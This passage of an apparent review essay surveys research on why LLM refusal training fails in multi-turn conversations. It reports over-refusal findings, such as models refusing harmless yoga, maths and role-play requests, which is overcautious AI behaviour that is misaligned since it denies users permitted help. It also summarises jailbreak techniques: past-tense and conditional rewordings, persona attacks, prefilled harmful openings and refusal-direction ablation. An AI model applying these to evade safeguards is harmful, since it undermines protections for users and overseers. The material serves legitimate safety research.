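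Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a program that errs with probability p on the expert's path can make up to pT² mistakes on average over T steps. To see where the square comes from, suppose that one slip makes every later step wrong. A slip at the first of ten steps results in ten mistakes, a slip at the second results in nine, and so on. With p = 1%, the expected total is about 0.53 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only its own step. Over 20 steps, the expected total rises almost fourfold, to about 1.97, but would only double, to 0.2, if each slip affected only its own step.

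The number of mistakes grows more slowly if the program can recover from a slip. When one slip leads to at most u extra mistakes, and p is the error rate on the path the program itself takes, the bound becomes upT, which grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues therefore let the program act, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, and train on those answers too. The equivalent for refusal training would be to let the model hold conversations and label the right reply at the points it reaches.

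Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, extend the analysis to dialogue. They compare a trained model with a reference model, such as the one that produced the stored conversations. Let dᵢ be the average difference between their replies at turn i of those conversations, counting from zero, and let R be the largest possible reward for a turn. Over H turns, their total expected rewards differ by at most

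R × [H d₀ + (H − 1)d₁ + … + d_{H−1}].

In a five-turn conversation, a difference at the first turn counts five times as much as the same difference at the last, because it can change the history for every later turn. For example, suppose a model acting as a maths tutor makes a small error and the student questions it. The conversation no longer resembles the stored lessons used in training, in which the tutor was always right. The model was never trained to correct itself, so it may make the error worse.

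Simulated users can supply the missing training conversations, but Wang and colleagues prove a second bound of the same form for the difference between simulated and real users. They found that off-the-shelf simulators often accepted wrong answers too readily or gave away the solution. Training on many simulated conversations can therefore still leave out the kinds that real people have.

Errors do not always compound, however. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies copying with the logarithmic loss, which is commonly used to train language models, and assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one rule throughout, the shortfall in performance grows only in proportion to the number of steps, even without any interaction. If the expert's actions are partly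 random, the shortfall can still grow with the square of that number. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, copies of an expert did no worse on longer tasks once the researchers had adjusted the reward for length. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

These results give limited reassurance about refusal training, because Foster and colleagues give the learner examples of the whole task, which in the racing game would mean complete laps. A dataset of single harmful messages covers only the start of a conversation, so even a learner that copied it perfectly would have no examples of what to do at the third turn.

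The analogy with driving is also imperfect because compounding starts with a mistake, and the first two replies in the museum example were not mistakes. A perfectly safe expert would also have talked about the object's history and described its variants. The user's questions led to an unfamiliar kind of conversation even though the model's answers were correct. Ross and Bagnell's analysis fits better when the model gives slightly too much help at one turn and the user builds on it at the next.

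### Equal training loss, different risk

*TRACE*, by Li and colleagues, gives the most detailed version of the coverage argument. The argument builds on their result that two models with equal loss on single messages can behave in opposite ways in conversation. In the proof, the training set is finite, so an attacker can open with a message longer than any prompt in it. Every later history contains that message, so no history in the conversation matches a training prompt. Suppose two models behave identically on the training prompts, but everywhere else one gives only safe replies and the other only harmful ones. Their training losses are equal, but over T turns the first gives no harmful replies and the second gives T.

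A preference loss can also improve without removing the danger. Suppose a rejected answer has two tokens and the second is harmful. Training might cut the probability of the first token from 50% to 0.5%, which makes the full answer 100 times less likely and improves the loss. But the probability of the harmful token after the first one might still be 95%. If a conversation makes the first token likely again, the harmful token will usually follow.

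Li and colleagues then ask when training on single messages would reduce the risk in conversation, and they answer by analyzing replies token by token. At a risky point in a reply, some of the possible next tokens would make the reply harmful. Q is the total probability of those tokens, written Q_base for the original model and Q_new for the newly trained one.

Training lowers Q, the model's probability of going wrong, at points inside the rejected answers. Let Δ measure this reduction, so that Q_new is at most exp(−Δ) times Q_base at those points. With Δ = 3, Q_new is at most about 5% of Q_base.

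The next step is to match a point in a conversation with a training point whose request has the same harmful intent. The match is imperfect, and ε measures how imperfect. The new model's Q may be up to exp(ε) times higher in the conversation than at the training point. The original model's Q may be up to exp(ε) times lower in the conversation than at the training point. Combining these two allowances with the suppression gives

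Q_new ≤ exp(2ε − Δ) × Q_base

at the point in the conversation.

Some risky points will have no suitable match. Let B be the expected sum of Q_base over all the risky points in a conversation, and let ρ be the share of B that comes from matched points. Finally, L, the leakage, adds up any increases in Q at the unmatched points, where training may have made the model worse. The matched points then contribute at most ρ exp(2ε − Δ)B, and the unmatched ones at most (1 − ρ)B + L. If every harmful reply contains at least one harmful token at a risky point, the expected number of harmful replies is at most

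[1 − ρ(1 − exp(2ε − Δ))]B + L.

Take ρ = 0.6, Δ = 3 and ε = 0.5. Then exp(2ε − Δ) is exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the factor in square brackets is 1 − 0.6 × 0.865, or about 0.48. If ε rises to 1.5, the exponent is zero and the factor is 1. The training has worked just as well on its own examples, but the bound no longer promises any reduction in conversation. These and two other cases show what matters most:

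| Matched share ρ | Suppression Δ | Mismatch ε | Factor on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Doubling Δ barely helps, because training harder on the same examples does not reduce the 40% of the risk that has no match. Raising the matched share to 0.9 more than halves the factor.

The factor of 0.48 does not mean that risk fell by 52%. B uses the original model's probabilities at points that the new model reaches in its own conversations, and the original model might have reached quite different points. Li and colleagues state this limit and say that a smaller factor does not prove that the new model is safer than the old one. B can also exceed the number of turns, because one reply may contain many risky tokens. If B were 25 in a ten-turn conversation, a factor of 0.48 would allow up to 12 harmful replies,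 more than the conversation could contain.

The team also didn't estimate ρ or ε for any real model. The two numbers depend on each other. If a match requires the same partial answer word for word, few points in a conversation will match, so ρ will be small. If looser matches count, ρ rises, but ε may rise with it. The theorem helps separate the ways training can fail to carry over, but it doesn't show which of them causes the failures people observe.

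### What coverage leaves unexplained

The proof about equal losses also applies to direct requests. Any finite training set leaves out almost all of them, so by the same argument a model could refuse every request in its training data and comply with every other one. But real models do extend refusals to messages outside their training data. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely failed on the single messages in Cisco's tests, and its developers can hardly have trained it on all of them. A lack of coverage therefore shows that failure in conversation is possible, but doesn't explain why it happens.

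The models' refusals also carry over to some unusual forms of a request better than to others. When Wei and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, GPT-4 still refused 84% of the requests and Claude v1.3 refused all of them, although both models often answered encoded requests. Perhaps respelled words are close enough to normal text for refusal training to work on them, or perhaps the developers had included such spellings in training, but outsiders can't tell which.

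Distance from the training data explains failures in conversations less well than failures on encoded text. The questions in the museum example are fluent, ordinary sentences, and on the surface they look far more like training data than a string of encoded letters does. To call the conversation "far away" anyway, we need a measure of distance that doesn't depend on whether the model failed. Otherwise we could attribute every failure to poor coverage and every success to good coverage, and no result could count against the view.

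Training data can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues compared methods that all used the same single-message examples, yet the resulting models differed widely in conversation. Cisco found that turning on reasoning roughly halved Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in conversation. Unless xAI had trained the two modes on different safety data, coverage cannot explain the difference. The model must already have been able to refuse many of those requests, and whether it did depended on how it produced the answer.

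Coverage still matters. If a model had only learned to refuse in reply to a first message, there would be little reason to expect reliable refusals at turn ten. If this view is right, adding conversations to the training data should also help most against attacks that resemble them, which researchers can check when they know what the training data contains.

Wei and colleagues' results give an early hint of this. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. Other kinds of attack still worked, and at least one of the 28 methods succeeded on each of the 32 requests. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role-play. The extra training had apparently taught it the shortcut of refusing the form, and a model can learn such a shortcut from a large training set as well as from a small one.

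## The view that models learn what a harmful request looks like, not what harm is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcut learning, a pattern found across machine learning. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role-play fits this pattern. Refusal training on blunt requests may teach a model to react to alarming words, commands or demands for instructions. An indirect conversation contains few of these, so such a model helps.

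### Stars, moons and blunt requests

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their locations. A rule about location gave the same answers as a rule about shape on pictures with the original layout, so neither training nor testing on such pictures could distinguish the two rules. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because the new data can contain the same pattern, just as most photographs of cows show grass however many one collects.

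Suppose a refusal dataset contains only commands, and that the harmful ones use alarming words while the harmless ones don't. At least three rules then fit the data perfectly, and they disagree only on messages that the dataset leaves out:

| Message | Refuse harm | Refuse alarming words | Refuse harm only in a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command, alarming words (in training) | refuses | refuses | refuses |
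| Harmless command, plain words (in training) | answers | answers | answers |
| Harmless command, alarming words | answers | refuses | answers |
| Harmful question, plain words | refuses | answers | answers |

A model that follows the rule about alarming words will refuse some harmless requests and help with some harmful ones, while one that follows the rule about commands errs only by helping too much. The rule about commands is an extra condition that the training data never contradicts. It isn't quite a shortcut like the one in the stars and moons example, because being a command doesn't predict refusal when the harmless messages are commands too.

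A model that learns a shortcut first may not go on to learn the real rule, because training changes a model in response to its errors, and a good shortcut leaves few. Under the usual loss, how much each example changes the model is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An example at p = 0.99 therefore changes the model about 50 times less than one at p = 0.5. Once a model reaches 99% by reacting to alarming words, further training does little to teach it what harm is.

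Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, report a similar pattern in a reasoning model during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model's safety came to depend on the markers of the chat template. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising. The researchers infer from these curves that the model had shifted to relying on alarming words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal faded. The evidence for dependence on the template is more direct, because several safety-trained models became less safe when the researchers removed the template and left the request unchanged.

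### Harmful requests put as history

The best-known evidence for this view is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). They had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 1% of the requests when asked directly and 88% when they were reworded. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

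Allowing 20 tries inflates these figures, as it did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. But the first rewording alone succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o, so extra tries can't explain most of the jump. A second judge gave lower success rates for 20 tries, at 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude and 9% for Llama.

The rewording worked almost every time on hacking and fraud for most models, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more words that signal harm, and that these words remain when the tense changes. If so, the models' refusals depended on vocabulary as well as grammar.

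The past tense accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers reworded the requests as questions about the future, GPT-4o still gave harmful help on 61% of them, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on only 5%. Both rewordings changed the type of sentence as well as the tense, turning commands into questions.

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a request's form separately from its content. The researchers put the same 100 requests into eight grammatical forms, including commands, statements, conditionals and questions in three tenses, and tested 16 open models with ten tries per form. Every model failed most often on the conditional form. Its failure rate was higher than that for plain commands by between 15 percentage points, for Tulu 3 70B, and 71, for Apertus 8B. Picking the worst form for each model tends to exaggerate the gap, but the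 gap remained for all 16 models when the researchers resampled the requests and picked the worst form again each time. Larger models were not reliably better, and in three of the eight families the larger model had the wider gap.

The commercial models in the 2024 study are now old, and Klerings and colleagues tested only open models. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 published attacks generally succeed less often against newer Llama and GPT models than against older ones. The 88% for GPT-4o is therefore probably a poor guide to current commercial models.

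Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it to refuse past-tense versions of half the requests and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, no attack succeeded, but over-refusal reached 22%. Those borderline requests were commands, so the test can't show whether the retrained model also began to refuse ordinary questions about history.

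### A feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues studied why Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, responds differently to commands. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in an early layer was active mainly on commands. When the researchers amplified it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered when the request wasn't phrased as a command. Amplifying randomly chosen features changed only about 18% of those replies on average.

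The opposite intervention, suppressing the feature on harmful commands, had a much weaker effect. The model replied in 23% of cases, and the reply was harmful in only 8%, so something other than the form of a command was still producing most refusals. Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. In a separate test, three larger models almost never refused everyday commands. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on harmful content and grammatical form together, much like the rule in the table's last column.

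To see whether training data could produce this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B from its base version on general instructions. One copy got no safety examples, and another got safety examples written only as commands. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries:

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% |
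| Statement | 27% | 5% |
| Question about the present | 69% | 38% |
| Question about the past | 86% | 58% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% |

Safety training on commands carried over well to statements, partly to questions and hardly at all to conditionals. A third copy of the model, trained on safety examples in all the forms, failed on only 8% of the conditionals, so the training data clearly matters. But the copy with no safety examples was already far more likely to give harmful help in response to a conditional than to a command, so refusal training didn't create the whole difference.

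Klerings and colleagues counted commands in the training data of three open model families and found that they made up 59% to 87% of prompts, depending on the stage. In two of the families, the safety examples were more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest of the data, and a question was slightly more likely than a command to be harmful. A model that had learned this pattern as a shortcut would refuse questions more often, yet these models refused them less. The researchers attribute this to the large number of commands in the rest of the data. That may be right, but it is a different mechanism from learning to rely on the location of a star or a moon.

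### An operation and an object

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined how safety training changes a model's weights. They treat an instruction as an operation on an object, and whether it is harmful depends on the pair rather than on either word alone. A request to design a bomb is harmful, but requests to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs are not.

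The team built an artificial language out of such pairs, which let them decide exactly which ones counted as unsafe. They taught small models to carry out the operations, then trained them to output a fixed "null" symbol for unsafe pairs. If a layer has weights W before this safety training and W + ΔW after it, its response to an input a changes from Wa to Wa + ΔWa. The added part, ΔWa, was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. Safety training left the model's ordinary abilities almost unchanged and added a small correction that acts on certain inputs.

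Such a correction can miss a disguised harmful request. Suppose its size equals the first of two numbers in a hidden state. A blunt harmful request at (0.9, 0.4) gets a correction of 0.9, and a harmless one at (0.05, 1.0) gets 0.05. If a disguised harmful request is at (0.1, 0.9), its correction is only 0.1, and the model carries it out almost as it would have before safety training.

Jain and colleagues found this pattern with several kinds of disguise. In one, they gave an operation a second name that the model understood but that never appeared in safety training. The model had learned more than a list of bad words, since it refused the unsafe pair under the first name, but it often failed to refuse the same pair under the second name. Successful attacks produced hidden states close to those of safe inputs and barely triggered the correction.

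But the team analysed only attacks that had worked. An input that the model answers will probably resemble other answered inputs by the last layers, whether or not the model detected the harm in earlier ones. The results therefore show how refusal fails, but not whether the model detected the harm. Enlarging ΔW beyond its trained size also made the weakest of the team's safety methods more robust to attacks and preserved performance on safe inputs, which suggests that disguised requests did trigger the correction slightly. Safe and unsafe instructions separated in the same way when the team repeated the clustering analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3, though these were single instructions and not conversations.

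### Over-refusal as the mirror image

If models react to how a request looks, they should also refuse harmless requests that look the same. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing only the harmful part from harmful training requests. They call what remains a refusal trigger. A request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet, for example, became one about getting into the cabinet legally. They then reworded each trigger in three steps, each further from the original. By the last step, the example asked only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

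Before safety training, their Llama 3 model refused under 4% of the triggers. Afterwards it refused 71.4% of them. The rate was 70.6% after the first rewording, 64.3% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Refusals became rarer as the requests looked less like the training data, as the shortcut view predicts. (The researchers detected refusals by stock phrases, which is less of a problem for harmless requests than for harmful ones, because a reply without such a phrase is probably a normal answer.)

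The 45.4% also suggests that the model had become too ready to refuse in general. In the same work, when about 22,000 general instructions made up the harmless half of its training data, the model also refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. When the researchers replaced those instructions with 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, the refusal rate fell to 0.99%. Perhaps the model had first learned to tell the harmful and harmless data apart by some broad difference in style, and the matched examples removed that difference. But the change also raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 1.36% to 7.95%.

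The wording of the refusals may encourage shortcuts too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the safe answers in a training set into a stock apology and the reason for refusing. After training on both, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest. After training on the reasons alone, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A model can give the same apology in response to any cue that signals a harmful request, but to give a reason that fits the request, it has to use more of what the request says. Training on reasons that named the requested action raised the XSTest figure to 80%.

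Models can also learn shortcuts based on meaning rather than wording. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests when the prompt claimed that the requests came from a lawyer or a supreme court. One Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording of the lawyer claim and 12 of 200 with another. The model was responding to what the claim meant, even though a lawyer's involvement hardly makes a request more harmful.

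### Grammar in nine small models

The boldest claim for the role of grammar comes from a 2026 analysis of nine small models. It used 20 sets of four sentences, each containing a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. It measured where the 80 sentences fell along a supposed refusal direction, then compared how much of the variation came from grammatical form and how much from content.

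The measure was partial η², which for each factor is

SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error),

where SS_factor is the variation that the factor accounts for and SS_error is the variation that no factor explains. Form scored 0.638 on average and content 0.083. (The two scores have different denominators, so they are not shares of one total.) Form had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five. In most of the sets, the neutral sentence even fell further along the direction than the harmful one.

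The result is weaker evidence against a refusal direction than it appears. The direction came from pairs of stock phrases, such as an apology and a cheerful agreement, rather than from refused and answered requests. The phrases in each pair differ in tone and sentence type as well as in willingness to help, so the direction may have captured style rather than refusal. Models without safety training also gave nearly the same results as models with it, which would be odd if the direction controlled refusal.

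The experiment's design also favours finding a larger effect for form than for content. The analysis averaged the hidden states of all the words, and changing a command into a statement alters the whole sentence, whereas changing the content altered little beyond the key words. And because a statement contains no request, a model has nothing to refuse.

The analysis also tried a second direction, built from the differences between harmful and neutral commands, and content scored only 0.006 on it. But this direction was the principal component of those differences, the line along which they vary most. Calculating a principal component usually involves subtracting the average first. If the analysis did so, it removed any shift from neutral to harmful that all 20 pairs shared, and that shift is what a harm direction should represent.

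Klerings and colleagues' work with Gemma 2 is better evidence because they derived a refusal direction from refused and answered requests and then changed the model's behaviour. It supports the more modest conclusion that grammar contributes to refusal. Their probes could still predict harmfulness from the models' hidden states about equally well in every grammatical form, so those states still contained information about harm.

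### Explanations in place of instructions

What a request asks for also strongly affects how recent commercial models respond. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, started with 7,664 prompts from public test sets and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the paper is about how an earlier refusal affects a later answer, but one experiment used only fresh chats. It used prompts that asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A language model rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead.

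Each rewritten request went to the same model four times, and in 263 of the 265 cases the model never refused. Jordan calculates that there would have been about 29 such cases if the rewriting had made no difference. Chance can't explain the gap, and a stricter way of counting disagreements between the judges still gives 257 cases with no refusals.

This doesn't prove that refusal depends on a request's form. An explanation of why fraudulent emails work is less useful to a fraudster than a finished email, so a model that gives the explanation but refuses to write the email may be judging harm quite well. Jordan chose rewrites whose answers would contain nothing usable, left out the test sets of plainly harmful requests, and started with prompts that the models already handled inconsistently. Jordan also notes that a control is missing, a rewrite that changes the wording but still asks for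 the same usable product. Without it, we can't tell how much of the change came from the wording and how much from the product requested.

The past-tense study comes closer to that control because its judges scored each answer against the original harmful goal. Some of the answers it counted as successes may still have been milder. The two judges differed by 23 points on GPT-4o, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often gave general information when the original request was for a finished text or a detailed method. The strongest evidence that form itself matters comes from the Gemma experiment, in which the researchers left the message unchanged and altered only the model's internal signal for a command.

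Changing a command into a question doesn't always make a model more willing to help, either. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, rewrote 32 requests for help with research misconduct as questions about whether the action was acceptable. Across eight models, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. A reply that says "no, that would be misconduct" probably counts as a refusal here, so the two rates don't measure quite the same behaviour. Even so, a rule such as "refuse commands and answer questions" can't explain the result. Stating outright which facts the user wanted to hide, which makes the harm plainer, also raised refusals, from 49% to 65%.

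Refusal seems to depend on both form and harm, in proportions that vary between models. The evidence that form matters is strong for small open models, where researchers have directly changed the training data and internal signals. It is weaker for recent commercial models, because good judgement would also produce the most striking result, Jordan's. An experiment could separate the effects of form and harm by varying the grammar and the product independently, then having experts rate how much each answer would help someone do harm.

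In the museum example, the user ends by asking how people made something in the past, the form that worked so well in 2024. If the user named the object and asked the same question in a new chat, the model might still answer. In that case, the earlier turns would have done little more than make the question sound natural.

But how the last message looks can't explain every failure. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the gradual approach ended with the forbidden request itself, yet it succeeded far more often than the same request at the start of a chat. A model that reacted only to how the last message looked would have refused about equally often in both cases.

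## The view that models recognise harm but do not act on it

A model could detect the harm in a conversation and still help if detecting harm and refusing are separate steps in its computation. Training on direct requests might link the two steps for blunt requests but not reliably for anything else. "Recognise" here means only that the model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless inputs.

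### One direction for refusal

This research began with a result that seemed to need only one step. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden states x for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless).

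They calculated r at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the reply, then kept the version that had the most effect on refusal and the least on everything else.

To remove the direction, the researchers set to zero the part of every hidden state that lies along r. If a hidden state had only two numbers and r pointed along the second, for example, the state (2, 5) would become (2, 0). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but they largely stopped refusing after this change. Adding r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because it said yoga could be dangerous.

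The yoga reply has two possible explanations. Adding r may have made the model see the request as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then produce a reason for refusing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the harmful instructions used to calculate r were also the ones the models refused.

Later work also questioned whether one direction is enough to explain refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many directions, which together form a cone, can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing hidden states along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. So a single direction is a useful simplification for changing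 how often a model refuses, but it doesn't fully describe how refusal works.

### Two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm from refusal by comparing two positions in the input, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. The hidden state at either position can reflect the whole instruction. But when they deleted the template tokens in between, models often stopped refusing the same request, so processing at those few tokens is apparently important to refusal.

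They sorted undisguised instructions into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmless ones that it refused and harmful ones that it answered. The model behaved correctly on the first two groups, and its hidden states for them formed two clusters. The other two groups were the main test, because in them the model's refusals did not match whether the instructions were harmful.

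At the last token of the instruction, the harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and the harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless one. Just before the reply, the answered harmful requests were instead closer to the other answered requests, and the refused harmless ones to the other refusals. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both groups clustered by harm in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

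The model refused the harmless requests even though they registered as harmless, which also counts against the view that models learn only what a harmful request looks like. If that view were right, the requests should have registered as harmful from the start. Klerings and colleagues' finding that probes could read harm about equally well in every grammatical form fits this pattern. A model might represent harm fairly accurately and still use a shortcut to decide whether to refuse.

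Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading that clustering can't rule out. The second position might also represent harm, but wrongly. The model would then answer a harmful request because it represents the request as harmless at that position.

### Judging harm and saying no

Steering the models by adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to their hidden states made them refuse harmless requests, so this result alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words.

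In their "reply inversion" test, they followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A harmful request now called for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a negative word, the reverse of the usual pattern. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
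|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change of judgement would, but the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases. If the refusal direction had made requests register as more harmful, it should have pushed the answers towards "Certainly", so it evidently doesn't represent harm. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

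The researchers also conclude that steering towards refusal generally left the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The cake example is weak evidence for this, because "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word the refusal direction promotes. Steering might have changed the judgement but hidden the change by favouring negative words.

To test whether the harm signal is useful, Zhao and colleagues built a detector that checks whether an instruction's hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They ran it on disguised requests that the models had failed to refuse. For requests that used persuasion, the detector based on Qwen2's hidden states was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 therefore represented about three-quarters of these requests as harmful but still complied. It represented the rest as harmless, so a missing link between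 recognising harm and refusing can't explain those failures.

The detector also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it wasn't simply flagging everything. A detector that did so would score 100% if tested only on harmful requests.

The harm signal also hardly changed when further training taught models to accept harmful instructions, even though their behaviour reversed. Refusal seems much easier to alter than the information about harm, as we would expect if developers had added refusal late in training to a model that could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

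### What different attacks suppress

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *HARC* whether successful attacks all exploit the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. They measured harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under attacks that asked the model to adopt a persona, reworded the request to seem innocent, or hid it in computer code.

They also looked for the signals while the model was writing its reply. For this they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply and calculated two more directions. The harm direction ran from ordinary replies to harmful ones, and the refusal direction ran from harmful replies to refusals. The results for Llama were roughly as follows:

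| Input | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | strong | strong | both strong |
| Persona | strong | suppressed | both strong |
| Innocent rewording | lower than for harmless requests | present | both strong |
| Code | close to harmless requests | close to harmless requests | weaker |

The persona attack fits this view best, because the harm signal was present without the refusal signal. The reworded requests, by contrast, had a lower harm signal than ordinary harmless requests. Chua and colleagues attribute this to wording that resembles educational or safety-minded questions. The model seems to have missed the harm in the request but detected it in its own answer.

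It is harder to explain why the model complied with the reworded requests, since the refusal signal was present. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They identified one component of Llama 2 7B that promotes refusal and another that promotes agreement, and scaled the refusal component's activity so that it averaged 1 on plain harmful requests. Under the same rewording attack, this component stayed at 0.9997, but the agreement component rose from −0.02 to 0.98, on a scale where harmless requests average 1. The agreement signal may have outweighed the refusal signal, which would mean that an attack can succeed without suppressing harm recognition or the refusal signal.

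The pattern was also less clear in Qwen, where persona and rewording attacks both left moderate to high levels of the two signals before the reply. When Chua and colleagues added three more model families, the separation between harm and refusal during the reply appeared in all five, but the separation before the reply, on which much of this explanation depends, varied from model to model.

Chua and colleagues measured the harm signal during the reply at the token where it peaked for each type of input, since different attacks produce their signals at different points. Their results therefore show that the signal appears somewhere in the early part of a reply, but not that it stays high.

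### Why recognition during the reply comes too late

If the harm signal returns while the model is writing, the model could in principle stop and refuse. Chua and colleagues say the signal comes too late to change the course of the reply, and they base their explanation on earlier work. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins.

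They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared a safety-trained model with its untrained base model at each token of those answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)],

where p(v) is the trained model's probability for a possible next token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If training raises the probability of the refusal token from 10% to 99%, D is about 2.2. If it raises the probability from 45% to 50%, D is only about 0.005. In both the Llama 2 and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

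The first few tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. Llama 2's chat model began its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal.

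Conversely, when the researchers started a safety-trained model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals naturally refuse at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise what would come next.

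Suppose a model has a 99% chance of refusing at the first token and a 0.01% chance of breaking off at each later token. If an attack gets it past the first token, the chance that it stops within the next 300 tokens is only about 3%. The hidden states may contain clear information about harm throughout, but training has hardly taught the model to respond to it in the middle of an answer.

The phrase "a few tokens deep" overstates the problem for some newer training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, standard preference training had some effect, averaging 3.3 across three models, while a method that presents the training examples in stages scored 9.0. An initial refusal also doesn't guarantee a safe reply, because He and colleagues found that some attacks led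 a model to refuse first and then help within the same reply.

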